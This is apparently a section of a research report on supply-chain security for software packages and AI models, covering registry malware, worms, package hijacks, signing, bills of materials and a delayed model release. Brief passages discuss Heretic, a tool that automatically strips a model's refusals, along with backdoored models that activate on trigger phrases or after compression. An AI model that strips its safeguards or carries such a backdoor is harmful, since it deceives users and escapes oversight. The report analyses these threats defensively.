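The security company ReversingLabs detected 891 malicious packages on PyPI in 2025, down from 1,575 in 2024, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). The company credits compulsory two-factor login and verified publishing for the drop, as Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis* reports. But the login rule was already in force throughout 2024, so it doesn't explain the drop well. Most PyPI malware also arrives in new packages, whose publishers can set up two-factor login like anyone else. Attackers may instead have moved from PyPI to npm, which had 90 percent of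 the malicious packages that ReversingLabs found in 2025.

Two-factor login also has two known gaps. A fake login page can trick people into giving away a code from a phone, and only about 52 percent of PyPI's active users had a method that resists this by the end of 2025 (PyPI, 2025). The larger gap is that a publishing token works without a login. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI packages from 2018 to 2026, and in six of them the attacker had only a publishing token.

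### Publishing through a verified build

Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived token. A maintainer tells the registry which code repository and which build script in that repository may publish the package. When the script runs on a service such as GitHub, the service issues a signed statement identifying the script. The registry compares the statement with what the maintainer registered and, if they match, accepts the upload. The permission to upload soon expires, so a thief would have to use it quickly.

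PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and npm followed in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. It is optional, but by the end of 2025 more than 50,000 PyPI projects were using it, and it handled over 20 percent of that year's uploads to PyPI.

Santos-Grueiro's study has the best comparative evidence on whether publishing records of verified builds helps. It covers 1,654 established npm packages that attackers hijacked between April 2023 and September 2026. Only 17.5 percent of them had ever published a release with such a record. Among npm packages that release regularly, the share was 26 percent in a random sample and 51 percent for the most popular ones. The lower share among hijacked packages suggests that verified builds may give some protection, but the comparison is weak because many of the attacks happened before the practice had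 spread, and about half of the hijacked packages with a record came from just two campaigns.

The record can also expose an attack, because a release that suddenly lacks it looks suspicious. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has had an optional rule that blocks such releases. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the rule would have caught at most 12 percent of the malicious versions. The rule also blocked installation of the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages. One old security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of those failures.

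Attackers have also taken over projects' builds and published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers. The rule used by pnpm would have caught none of these versions.

### Shai-Hulud

On September 14, 2025, GitHub learned of a worm called Shai-Hulud that was spreading through npm. When a programmer installed an infected package, a script ran automatically and searched the computer for passwords and tokens. If the script found an npm token, it used the token to publish infected versions of that programmer's packages, and anyone who installed those could spread the worm further. GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

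A second wave in November looked for more kinds of credentials and was harder to detect, according to GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025). It could also destroy data. ReversingLabs counted more than 1,000 compromised packages across both waves. GitHub warns that attackers can keep some stolen tokens for weeks or months, so removing every infected package doesn't end an attack.

The attack had not reached PyPI by late November. Some PyPI tokens had turned up in the compromised repositories, and PyPI (2025) revoked them as a precaution. On June 8, 2026, however, attackers with stolen tokens published infected versions of six Python packages for biology research in under a minute, according to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*. All six were quarantined within half an hour.

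npm has since changed several defaults. Version 12 of its installer no longer runs installation scripts unless the user approves them, which takes away the worm's quickest way of starting. An important account also becomes read-only for 72 hours when its email address changes, so that the real owner has time to react. Maintainers can choose to have each release wait until a person approves it with a second factor. GitHub described these changes in 2026 but gave no figures on their effect.

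### An AI package compromised twice

LiteLLM is a program that lets developers use models from many companies, or models on their own machines, through one interface. It often stores the access keys for all of them, which makes it an attractive target.

In March 2026, attackers obtained a LiteLLM publishing token through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner, and uploaded two malicious releases to PyPI. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), a user first reported them after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined them 1 hour and 12 minutes later. By then they had more than 119,000 downloads.

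LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so in the 152 minutes of exposure one would expect

152 × 1,700 ≈ 258,000 installs

The poisoned releases made up about 46 percent of that total. They went to machines that took the newest version, while the rest were set to install a particular older one. If downloads came at a steady rate, about 56,000 happened after the first report, so a faster response could have prevented nearly half. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) quotes an early estimate of 46,996 downloads, but that estimate covered only 46 minutes. Downloads overstate the number of victims because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

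LiteLLM then adopted trusted publishing, as PyPI recommends. On October 21 attackers compromised it again, this time through the project's own release system. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains how:

- In May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. Staff noticed the mistake but never revoked the key.
- On October 10, the attacker used the key to get into the tool, and found a GitHub token there that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub treated the token as already past two-factor login.
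- With the owner's powers, the attacker switched off protections on the release system and pointed it at a malicious copy of the code.
- Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to publish faster, so the attacker could start the release with one stolen identity and approve it with another.

The real release system then built, signed and published the malware. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malware's signature and origin therefore looked correct. The release was on PyPI for 1 hour and 43 minutes. Copies in another format stayed up for almost an hour longer, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could delete them.

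Four weeks later, two releases of Microsoft's official agent-framework package contained a program that stole credentials whenever Python started, even if nobody used the package. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) traces both releases to the legitimate publisher's account. Blocking installation scripts wouldn't have stopped this malware or October's, because both ran the next time Python started.

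### How fast malware comes down

Registries have become much faster at removing malware, although the figures measure different things.

| What the researchers or registry measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to public report, several registries (*Backstabber's Knife Collection*) | Before mid-2020 | Mean 209 days, median 67 days |
| Report to resolution, all malware reports (PyPI) | 2025 | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours |
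| Time online, 41 releases made with stolen credentials (Santos-Grueiro) | 2018 to 2026 | Median 3.1 hours |
| Upload to quarantine, LiteLLM (PyPI) | March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Upload to freeze, LiteLLM (Wang) | October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes |

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) includes obscure packages that few people installed, which can go unnoticed for years. According to *CHASE*, one package that stole cloud passwords was on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads. PyPI starts counting only when somebody reports a package. Even so, part of the improvement is real, because the time that reported malware had been live on PyPI fell from months and days to hours and minutes during 2024, according to PyPI (2024).

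PyPI's administrators can quarantine a package before they are certain it is malicious, because quarantine blocks installation without deleting the package and can be reversed. They quarantined about 140 projects between August and the end of 2024 and later removed all but one (PyPI, 2024). The remaining project had hidden its code in a way that PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner fixed that. PyPI has since let reports from trusted researchers trigger a quarantine automatically. In the first well-documented case, the telnyx package, which the March attackers also poisoned, was quarantined 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report. That was longer than people took to deal with LiteLLM.

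Scanners can find malware before any user reports it, but false alarms limit how far a registry can automate removal. npm receives over 30,000 packages a day, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones would block about 300 legitimate releases daily. GitHub, which owns npm, therefore has a person confirm each detection before removing a package. Older scanners had much higher false alarm rates, and in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023), one tool flagged 86 percent of harmless packages. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a newer scanner that its makers ran on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, few enough for one person to check easily. The trial couldn't measure how much malware the scanner missed.

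### Copies that outlive a removal

Many organisations run mirrors, which are copies of PyPI that give people nearby faster downloads. Some mirroring software copies new packages but not deletions. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* searched mirrors for 2,035 known malicious packages and found 1,661 (82 percent) on the one at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The mirrors run by Huawei and Alibaba's cloud service each had under 5 percent, so operators can avoid the problem. *IntelliRadar* (2024) still found over 1,000 malicious packages on mirrors, and noted that PyPI does not formally notify mirror operators when it removes a package.

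These mirrors increase displacement even though nobody uses them to look for malware, because a user who mistypes a name there can still get a package that PyPI deleted years ago. Smaller model hubs copy Hugging Face in much the same way, so a tainted model could survive on them after Hugging Face removes it. Shared lists of file fingerprints would also help here, because hubs that wanted to protect their users could apply the lists automatically.

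### Waiting a day before installing

Registries now remove most poisoned updates within hours, so users can avoid nearly all of them by waiting a while before installing a new release. Santos-Grueiro calculated that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks, and a seven-day wait 40. The wait doesn't depend on signatures or build records, so it would also have kept out the October version of LiteLLM.

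Waiting before installing a new release has better evidence behind it than any other measure in this field, and several tools now do it by default. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day before installing a new release, unless no older release fits. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has waited three days before proposing an update to programmers.

Waiting to install updates also delays repairs. Dependabot makes an exception for security fixes, which is sensible as long as an attacker can't pass off malware as a fix. Waiting also helps only if somebody notices the malware in the meantime. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March, and some presumably came from people who had installed it. If everyone waited a day, detection would depend more on scanners and on researchers who inspect new releases, and might take longer. That risk is a better reason to fund those researchers than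 to install updates at once.

### The removal and return of youtube-dl

When PyPI took down the poisoned LiteLLM package, nobody objected, and its users went back to a clean version. Users are less likely to accept the removal of a program they want.

youtube-dl is a free program that saves videos from YouTube and many other sites. On October 23, 2020, GitHub removed it, along with 17 copies, after a complaint from the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies. The complaint argued that the program bypassed YouTube's technical protections, which US copyright law can forbid even when the user has a lawful purpose for the video. It also pointed out that the program's built-in tests used music videos by well-known artists.

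New copies appeared on GitHub within days. One user exploited the way GitHub stores proposed changes to make the whole program appear inside GitHub's archive of takedown notices. GitHub warned that people who kept reposting the program could lose their accounts. The program stayed on PyPI, where its developers released new versions in November while their GitHub page was still down.

GitHub restored the project on November 16, after 24 days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had sent a letter disputing the legal claim, and the developers had changed the tests. GitHub promised that lawyers and engineers would review such complaints in future and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers.

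The removal therefore had little effect on who could get the program, and probably made it better known. Most development later moved to an offshoot called yt-dlp, mainly because the original team had become slow to accept changes. The dispute burdened the developers, their lawyers and GitHub, as well as Uberspace, a small German firm whose only involvement was hosting the project's website. Three record companies sued Uberspace and won in a Hamburg court in 2023, although the site only linked to the code on GitHub.

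### Yuzu and its copies

Yuzu was a program for playing Nintendo Switch games on an ordinary computer. On February 26, 2024, Nintendo sued the company behind it for helping people bypass the console's encryption. Within about a week, the developers settled, agreeing to pay $2.4 million and stop work on Yuzu. They also shut down Citra, their program for an older Nintendo console.

Within days, other people published successors based on Yuzu's open-source code. The code-hosting site GitLab removed the page of one of them, Suyu, in March after a legal complaint, and Suyu moved to its own server. At the end of April, GitHub took down 8,535 repositories in response to a single complaint from Nintendo. GitHub applied the complaint to the entire network of copies, so the total includes copies that people had saved and never touched again.

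Copies survived this removal too, but development was disrupted far more than youtube-dl's had been. The original team was gone, the early successors split a small number of volunteers between them, and several soon stalled. Ryujinx, a rival program with its own code, closed in October 2024 after Nintendo approached its lead developer. By 2025, after a long interruption, descendants of Yuzu such as Eden were releasing new versions again.

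The lawsuit probably did most of this damage. Yuzu's developers had stopped work almost two months before GitHub removed the 8,535 copies, and copies don't get bug fixes or support for new games unless someone maintains them. Suing the people who maintain a program therefore seems to slow its development more than deleting the files does. Nobody has published how many users gave up in either case, so both are weak evidence about displacement.

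### GitHub's rules on exploit code

In March 2021, GitHub deleted a researcher's working demonstration of an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released a fix days earlier, but many servers still lacked it. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub and partly because they routinely publish such code to test defences. Criminals were exploiting the flaw before the demonstration appeared.

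GitHub asked for comments and published new rules in June. The rules explicitly allow research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, even when somebody could misuse the results. They forbid using GitHub in direct support of an attack, for example as the server from which malware fetches its instructions. If people are widely abusing research in an ongoing attack, GitHub may restrict access to that research, usually by requiring visitors to log in. It treats deletion as a last resort, and owners can appeal.

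No one has measured whether these rules reduce attacks. They are easier to apply consistently than a rule about what a tool was designed for, because moderators can look for an attack in progress instead of guessing at the author's intentions. They also leave most dangerous code online. Hugging Face could similarly require a login for a model stripped of its safeguards while that model is being used in a known campaign. But a model running on an attacker's own computer leaves few traces, so moderators would seldom learn which model to restrict.

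### Runtimes and tools that strip safeguards

Registries are well placed to prevent integrity harm in runtimes. Someone who installs vLLM wants the real vLLM, and quarantine and a waiting period help them get it. Model hubs could adopt similar measures. A hub could hold back a suspicious file without deleting it, and the programs that download models could by default skip any version less than a day old. People seldom need a model within hours of its release, so the wait would be a minor inconvenience. But the wait would work less well for models than for packages, because a package that steals passwords can be detected when it sends them somewhere, whereas a backdoored model may do nothing unusual until its trigger phrase appears in a prompt.

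PyPI also distributes Heretic, the tool that removes a model's refusals automatically. Its users want it, so removing it would resemble the youtube-dl case. Python's installer can fetch a program straight from GitHub with one slightly longer command, and a user who couldn't do that could download one of the thousands of models that others have already stripped. If 95 percent of would-be users took one of these routes (an invented figure), then even with C and D both at 1 the removal would prevent only

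1 × 1 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.05

or 5 percent of the harmful use. The security researchers who use such tools openly would be the likeliest to obey the rule and go without.

Pressure on the developer, as in the Yuzu case, might do more, since Heretic needs occasional changes to handle new kinds of models. But an emulator takes years to write, while abliteration is a published technique that a competent programmer can implement in a short script. Nintendo also had a legal claim, whereas Alibaba would struggle to find one against someone who modifies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the Apache licence allows modification.

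## Signatures, component lists and updates: measured uptake

A registry can also keep a program available but tell people more about it, such as who published the file, what other software it contains and whether a safer version exists. This mostly protects users from bad files, and only if the information is acted on, which seldom happens unless the response is automated.

### How a signature works

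Suppose Alibaba wants people to be able to check their copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It first runs each file through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3.

Alibaba then signs the fingerprint with a private key that it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. In RSA, the most common method on the Java and Python registries, both keys are exponents. In a toy version, the private exponent is 2753, the public exponent is 17, and "mod 3233" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 3233. If the fingerprint were 65, Alibaba would compute

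65^2753 mod 3233 = 588

and publish 588 as the signature. A user who downloads the file calculates its fingerprint and applies the public key to the signature:

588^17 mod 3233 = 65

The two numbers match, so this is the file that Alibaba signed. If someone had altered the file, its fingerprint would no longer be 65. (Anyone can work out the private key from a number as small as 3233, so real keys run to hundreds of digits.)

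A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. The user also has to know that the public key belongs to Alibaba, and confirming this has caused most of the problems in practice.

### Signatures that few people made and fewer checked

Until May 2023, PyPI accepted signatures made with PGP, an encryption system from 1991. Publishers had to create a key, maintain it and put the public half on a key server where users could find it. Stufft (2023), in *Removing PGP from PyPI*, reported an audit of the previous three years. Publishers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures in that time, made with 1,069 keys. About 30 percent of the keys weren't on the major key servers, and nearly half of the rest had expired or had no valid link to an identity, so only 36 percent of the keys allowed a meaningful check.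 Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, the signatures would have covered 0.3 percent of the files uploaded in the same period.

PyPI's administrators may have caused some of the low uptake of signatures. In *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a discussion among Python developers, one participant pointed out that the administrators had talked about dropping the feature for years, which gave publishers little reason to adopt it. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that signing on PyPI fell after the site removed signatures from its web pages in 2018.

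They compared PyPI with three other registries, including Hugging Face:

| Registry | Signing rule | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Required since 2005 | 97.1% of files | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged programs) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% of image versions | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Optional, dropped in May 2023 | 0.2% of files | 48.4% |
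| Hugging Face (models) | Optional | 0.1% of recorded changes | 23.9% |

Maven requires signatures, so nearly all publishers signed, but about a quarter of the signatures were invalid, mostly because the key had expired or was missing. Docker's tool prevents faulty signatures, so every signature was valid, but few publishers used it. On Hugging Face, publishers signed only about 1,240 of two million changes. The site doesn't publish their keys, so outsiders have to rely on its own "verified" mark.

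Schorlemmer and colleagues also examined whether outside events affected signing. The 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malware in updates to widely used software, made no discernible difference, and neither did the US government's response. Signing on Docker Hub rose after a 2019 redesign that showed users more about each image, but the researchers can't be sure the redesign was the cause. Publishers who had signed a package once usually kept signing it, so getting started seems to be the main obstacle.

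Even a good signature offers no protection if nobody checks it. Docker Content Trust, the system behind Docker Hub's perfect score, checks signatures only for users who switch it on. According to Docker (2026), fewer than 0.05 percent of downloads rely on it. The underlying software no longer has maintainers, and Docker will shut the service down on December 8, 2026. Java's Maven tool doesn't check PGP signatures by default either, so most of the signatures that Maven Central requires are probably never checked.

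Debian, a version of Linux, shows that default checking can work. Its package manager refuses software from an unsigned source unless the user overrides the refusal, and the system comes with the keys needed for checking. Default checking is much easier for Debian because it builds and signs its own packages, so users need to trust only a few keys instead of one for every publisher.

### Signing without keys to look after

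Sigstore, a free public service, removes the need for publishers to keep a key. It builds on trusted publishing, in which a build service such as GitHub vouches for the script that uploads a release:

- The build service gives Sigstore a short-lived proof of which project and script is running.
- Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key.
- The script signs the package's fingerprint with the temporary key and then discards it.
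- Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where anyone can look for signatures that shouldn't exist.

The signed record, called an attestation, identifies the repository and script that produced the file. The drawback, as the Linux news site LWN notes, is that everyone now depends on a few providers to confirm identities.

PyPI's standard publishing script for GitHub has created attestations by default since October 29, 2024. According to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), this let about 20,000 packages start signing without their maintainers changing anything. PyPI learned from the PGP audit and now checks attestations at upload, rejecting any it can't verify (PyPI, 2024). PyPI reported that 17 percent of uploads in 2025 had an attestation, a far higher share than PGP signatures ever reached.

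Estimates of uptake depend heavily on which packages are counted. Santos-Grueiro found such records for about half of the popular npm packages that release regularly. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined the latest release of every package on four registries and found the records for 2.0 to 6.6 percent. Registries contain many packages that nobody has updated in years, so the higher figure is more relevant to the software people install.

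Verification is still weakest on users' own machines. When PyPI introduced attestations, its standard installer, pip, didn't check them, so users had to trust that PyPI had done so. The most developed check of this kind is a pnpm rule that blocks releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones, but it is optional. Santos-Grueiro found it switched on in 4,516 public GitHub repositories, 37 percent of which exempted at least one release.

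A program could instead record who signed the last release and warn the user if the signer changes. The newest format for Python lock files, which record exactly what a project installs, can store this information, as *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains. But the program needs a rule for which changes matter. Sigstore's certificates name the exact branch or version label of the code, and when Santos-Grueiro required an exact match, 76 percent of the packages with at least two signed releases triggered an alert, which is too many for a default setting. Ignoring the branch and version label reduced that to 14 percent.

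After malware got into the Python package Ultralytics in 2024, investigators used attestations to work out what had happened, according to Martin-Jones in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*.

### Correctly signed malware

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files in 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries. All of them had valid attestations naming the right project and the right script. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the group that maintains the SLSA standards for secure builds, explains how the attackers did this. They proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured script ran the proposed code with the project's privileges. That code put malware in a store of reusable files, and the real release script later loaded it. The malware then read the release script's identity proof from the computer's memory and used it to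 sign and publish the packages.

The worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. An ordinary signature check would have accepted all of TanStack's malicious files. SLSA argues that fully isolating builds from one another would have blocked this route, and that npm's standard records don't require such isolation. Both of the runs that published malware ended with an error, so an alert for any package published during a failed run could have exposed the attack within minutes.

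XZ Utils is a compression program included in most versions of Linux. Its only maintainer was overworked, and from 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent in helpful changes and gradually earned the right to publish releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could let its author run commands on certain Linux servers. Jia Tan signed the release with their own key, not a stolen one, so the signature was valid.

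Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor 34 days later, after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few production servers. Waiting a week before installing new releases works well against stolen accounts but wouldn't have helped here. A longer wait did protect many people, because the stable versions of Linux hadn't yet adopted the release.

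A signature doesn't protect users if the person entitled to sign is malicious. In principle, users could detect tampering by rebuilding a release from its public source code and comparing the result with the published version. Part of the XZ backdoor was in the downloadable release but not in the public repository. However, releases of such programs normally contain generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra script didn't look suspicious.

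Solarin and colleagues measured how well such comparisons work today. They tried to rebuild the latest releases of 34,005 packages automatically, using only public information. For npm packages without attestations, the process finished in 50.9 percent of cases, and 52.9 percent of the finished rebuilds matched, apart from differences that don't affect how the program runs. The share verified was therefore

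0.509 × 0.529 ≈ 27 percent

The same calculation gives 32 percent for PyPI and 65 percent for Crates.io, the Rust registry, whose packages usually record the exact version of their source code. About seven in ten npm packages fail the check for innocent reasons, so a failure gives an investigator very little information. Attestations raised the verified share of the same packages by at most 3.6 percentage points, because they don't record details such as the versions of the build tools. Liu and Tsai had the same difficulty when they tried to rebuild compressed models.

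### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists a program's components, with their versions and suppliers. Software can read the list, so a company that learns of a flaw in one component can search its SBOMs for every product that contains it. An SBOM can't reveal an unknown backdoor. A correct one for an affected Linux system would have listed only the new version of XZ, but once Freund had published his discovery, the owner could have used that entry to identify the system as affected.

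President Biden's executive order of May 2021, which followed the SolarWinds attack, promoted software bills of materials (SBOMs) for software sold to the US government. That July, the Commerce Department listed the minimum contents of an SBOM, including each component's name, version and supplier and how the components depend on one another. In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to collect statements from suppliers about their security practices and allowed them to demand SBOMs too. The office withdrew that policy in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

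Many of the resulting lists were incomplete. In 2023 the security company Chainguard checked about 3,000 SBOMs from open-source projects and found that only 1 percent had every element on the government's list. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation*, ran four popular SBOM tools on 7,876 projects. The tools produced different lists for the same projects, and all four left out components. A company may wrongly conclude that it is safe if it searches an incomplete SBOM.

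SBOMs also do not record how a file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that two copies from different registries would have the same SBOM, even if one registry were an impostor.

### Four years of downloading Log4Shell

People may not replace a dangerous component even when they can find out that they have it. Log4j is a component that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021, a flaw known as Log4Shell became public. It let an attacker take over many of these programs just by getting them to record a particular line of text. Few software flaws have had more publicity, and a fixed version was available almost at once.

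Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, has counted the downloads since then:

| When | Share of Log4j downloads with the flaw |
|---|---|
| December 2021, soon after the fix | 43% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2024 | 13% |
| 2025 | 13% |

The first figure is from ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*, and the next two are from SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* (2024). In 2025, vulnerable versions still made up about 13 percent of 299.6 million Log4j downloads, or roughly 39 million, according to Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025). Among ten countries with many developers, the share ranged from 8 to 29 percent.

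These percentages overstate how many programs are still exposed, because automated systems download the same old version repeatedly. ITPro's *Log4j* reported that two years after the discovery, the security company Veracode examined 38,278 applications that used Log4j and found a version with the flaw in 2.8 percent of them, or about 1,070. Veracode's figure may be too low for software in general, since organisations that have their code scanned are probably more careful than most.

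Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) blames habit more than ignorance. Developers choose a component once and never revisit it, or get it indirectly through another component that nobody feels responsible for. Managers reward new features over maintenance. Sonatype sells tools for these problems, but its explanation fits the data. Publicity and new versions got most people to update in the first three years, and then progress seems to have stopped.

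Maven Central still offers the flawed versions because removing them would break programs that depend on them. It could slow those downloads or require developers to confirm them. Either would probably do more than another warning, because much of the remaining traffic presumably comes from automated systems, which a warning wouldn't stop.

A fix for a model would be even harder to spread. Software tools can recognise an old version of Log4j by its number and suggest a newer one. But a faulty model may have hundreds of derivatives under other names, and its replacement may answer differently enough that users have to test everything again.

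### Who signs models, and who checks

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, settings and vocabulary, so signing only one would leave the others open to tampering. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing them all together. The publisher's program calculates a fingerprint for every file, puts the fingerprints in a list and signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so the model doesn't change. Publishers can use Sigstore or their own keys. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains the standard.

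Nvidia has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. IBM's *Signature verification* explains that to check a signature, users have to install a separate program, make sure they haven't changed any file, and give the exact identity IBM used to sign. Few home users will do that. Maruseac, who leads the standard's working group and now works at OpenAI, said in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, is going further by having its upload tool sign models automatically and its servers then check the signatures.

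Kaggle's approach has the two features that helped PyPI's attestations succeed, automatic signing and a check at upload, but it still lacks a check on the user's computer. In July 2026, Maruseac said that verification might come to PyTorch, the most popular library for running models in research, and that volunteers could add it to Ollama. Most home users get their models through Hugging Face, llama.cpp or Ollama, so today's signatures protect few of them.

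A hub could also sign every file itself, as npm does with its packages. That would take no effort from uploaders and would protect people who download from a mirror or over an insecure connection. Signing wouldn't help if an intruder changed a file inside the hub before it was signed, which is a concern after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

None of this prevents misuse, since someone who strips a model of its safeguards can sign the result like any other publisher.

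### What compression does to a signature

Alibaba's signature covers the exact bytes that Alibaba published. Quantization compresses the model and changes those bytes, so the compressed copy fails the signature check whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

A developer could avoid this by publishing and signing its own compressed versions. Sharif's internet draft, which is one person's work and has no official standing, proposes signatures for both full-precision and quantized weights. Qwen already publishes compressed versions of its 7B model, so signing those would take little extra work. But people also want formats and sizes that the developer doesn't offer, and fine-tuned models come from someone else.

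For those, each person who changes a model would have to sign a statement about the change. Write H(A) for the fingerprint of Alibaba's original and H(B) for that of the compressed copy. The chain would then consist of

- Alibaba's signature on H(A)
- the repackager's signature on a statement containing H(A), H(B) and the settings used

A user's program would calculate the fingerprint of the downloaded file, find it in the repackager's statement as H(B), and check that Alibaba had signed the H(A) in the same statement. If somebody had swapped either file, the fingerprints wouldn't match.

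The current standard isn't designed for this, because each signature file can hold only one kind of statement. A model that has gone through many steps might therefore come with dozens of files. Maruseac's group plans to combine them into one file in the next major version. It first considered putting each signed statement on its own line, but anyone could then delete an inconvenient line without invalidating the others. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, treats chains of signed statements as a second stage, after basic signatures. At a third stage, according to CoSAI, software would use the statements to apply an organisation's rules automatically.

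Even with a complete chain, users would still have to trust the repackager's claim that B came from A. For a plain conversion, someone else could check this by rebuilding the file, as Liu and Tsai did, if the statement recorded all the necessary settings. Hugging Face could also do the conversion on its own machines and sign the statement, so users would have to trust one company instead of many volunteers. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat, because it needs the training data and far more computing power, and small differences between machines can change the result.

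Even with a complete chain, a model that its maker designed to misbehave only after compression would pass every one of these checks.

### Bills of materials for models

The two main formats for software bills of materials (SBOMs), CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models, such as training data, parent models and licences. An SBOM with these fields is often called an AI bill of materials. Maruseac hopes to generate these automatically from signed statements, using the program GUAC. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, GUAC could then list every model trained on it. This looks achievable with today's tools inside one company.

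On a public hub, component lists would depend on what uploaders choose to disclose. Many developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, so that part of the list would be blank or vague. Parent models are easier to declare, but Chen and colleagues found gaps in those declarations, so a search for derivatives of a flawed model could miss almost a third of them. Hugging Face could fill in some of the gaps by comparing the weights of the models it hosts.

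## Release delays, licences and legal duties in practice

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can decide who tries the model first and what terms to attach. After that, it can rely only on its licence and the legal duties of other people. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and made unusual use of the time before release.

### The two weeks before GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights. Further training had improved the model's hacking skills "faster than we expected", according to Z.ai's model card. Axios reported that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, in controlled environments. The testers included Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and security firms such as Qi An Xin, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

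Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen, who reported on the launch. Only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai reserved its most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That limit applies to Z.ai's own service and has no effect on a downloaded copy.

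The partners had between 11 and 14 days, depending on which release date is correct. noze dates the weights to August 25, while Cornelißen gives August 28, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 also reported that Z.ai announced the release that evening. The dates may differ because Z.ai uploaded the files before it opened the page to the public.

Z.ai keeps a public register of the software flaws its models have found, and on August 18 noze counted 2,436 of them in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 as critical or high severity. It had disclosed 53, about 2 percent, and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential. The register records disclosures rather than repairs, so it can't show how many flaws the projects fixed before the weights came out.

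The projects probably fixed only a small share of the 2,436 flaws within two weeks. Fixing them all would have meant repairing about 174 a day, and volunteers run many of the projects. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Users then have to install the fixes, which owners of exposed Ollama servers hardly ever do.

Keeping the flaws confidential also protects less once the model is public, because anyone with enough hardware can run GLM-5.3 on the same projects and find some of the flaws again. Still, the maintainers Z.ai did warn had a head start. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs if their maintainers asked.

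A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, seems to have been delayed less. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released Flash's weights before the larger model's. By September 2, Flash had 441,348 downloads and the larger model had 94,403, according to noze. The hacking scores on GLM-5.3's model card don't cover Flash, so it is hard to tell whether releasing Flash earlier undermined the larger model's delay.

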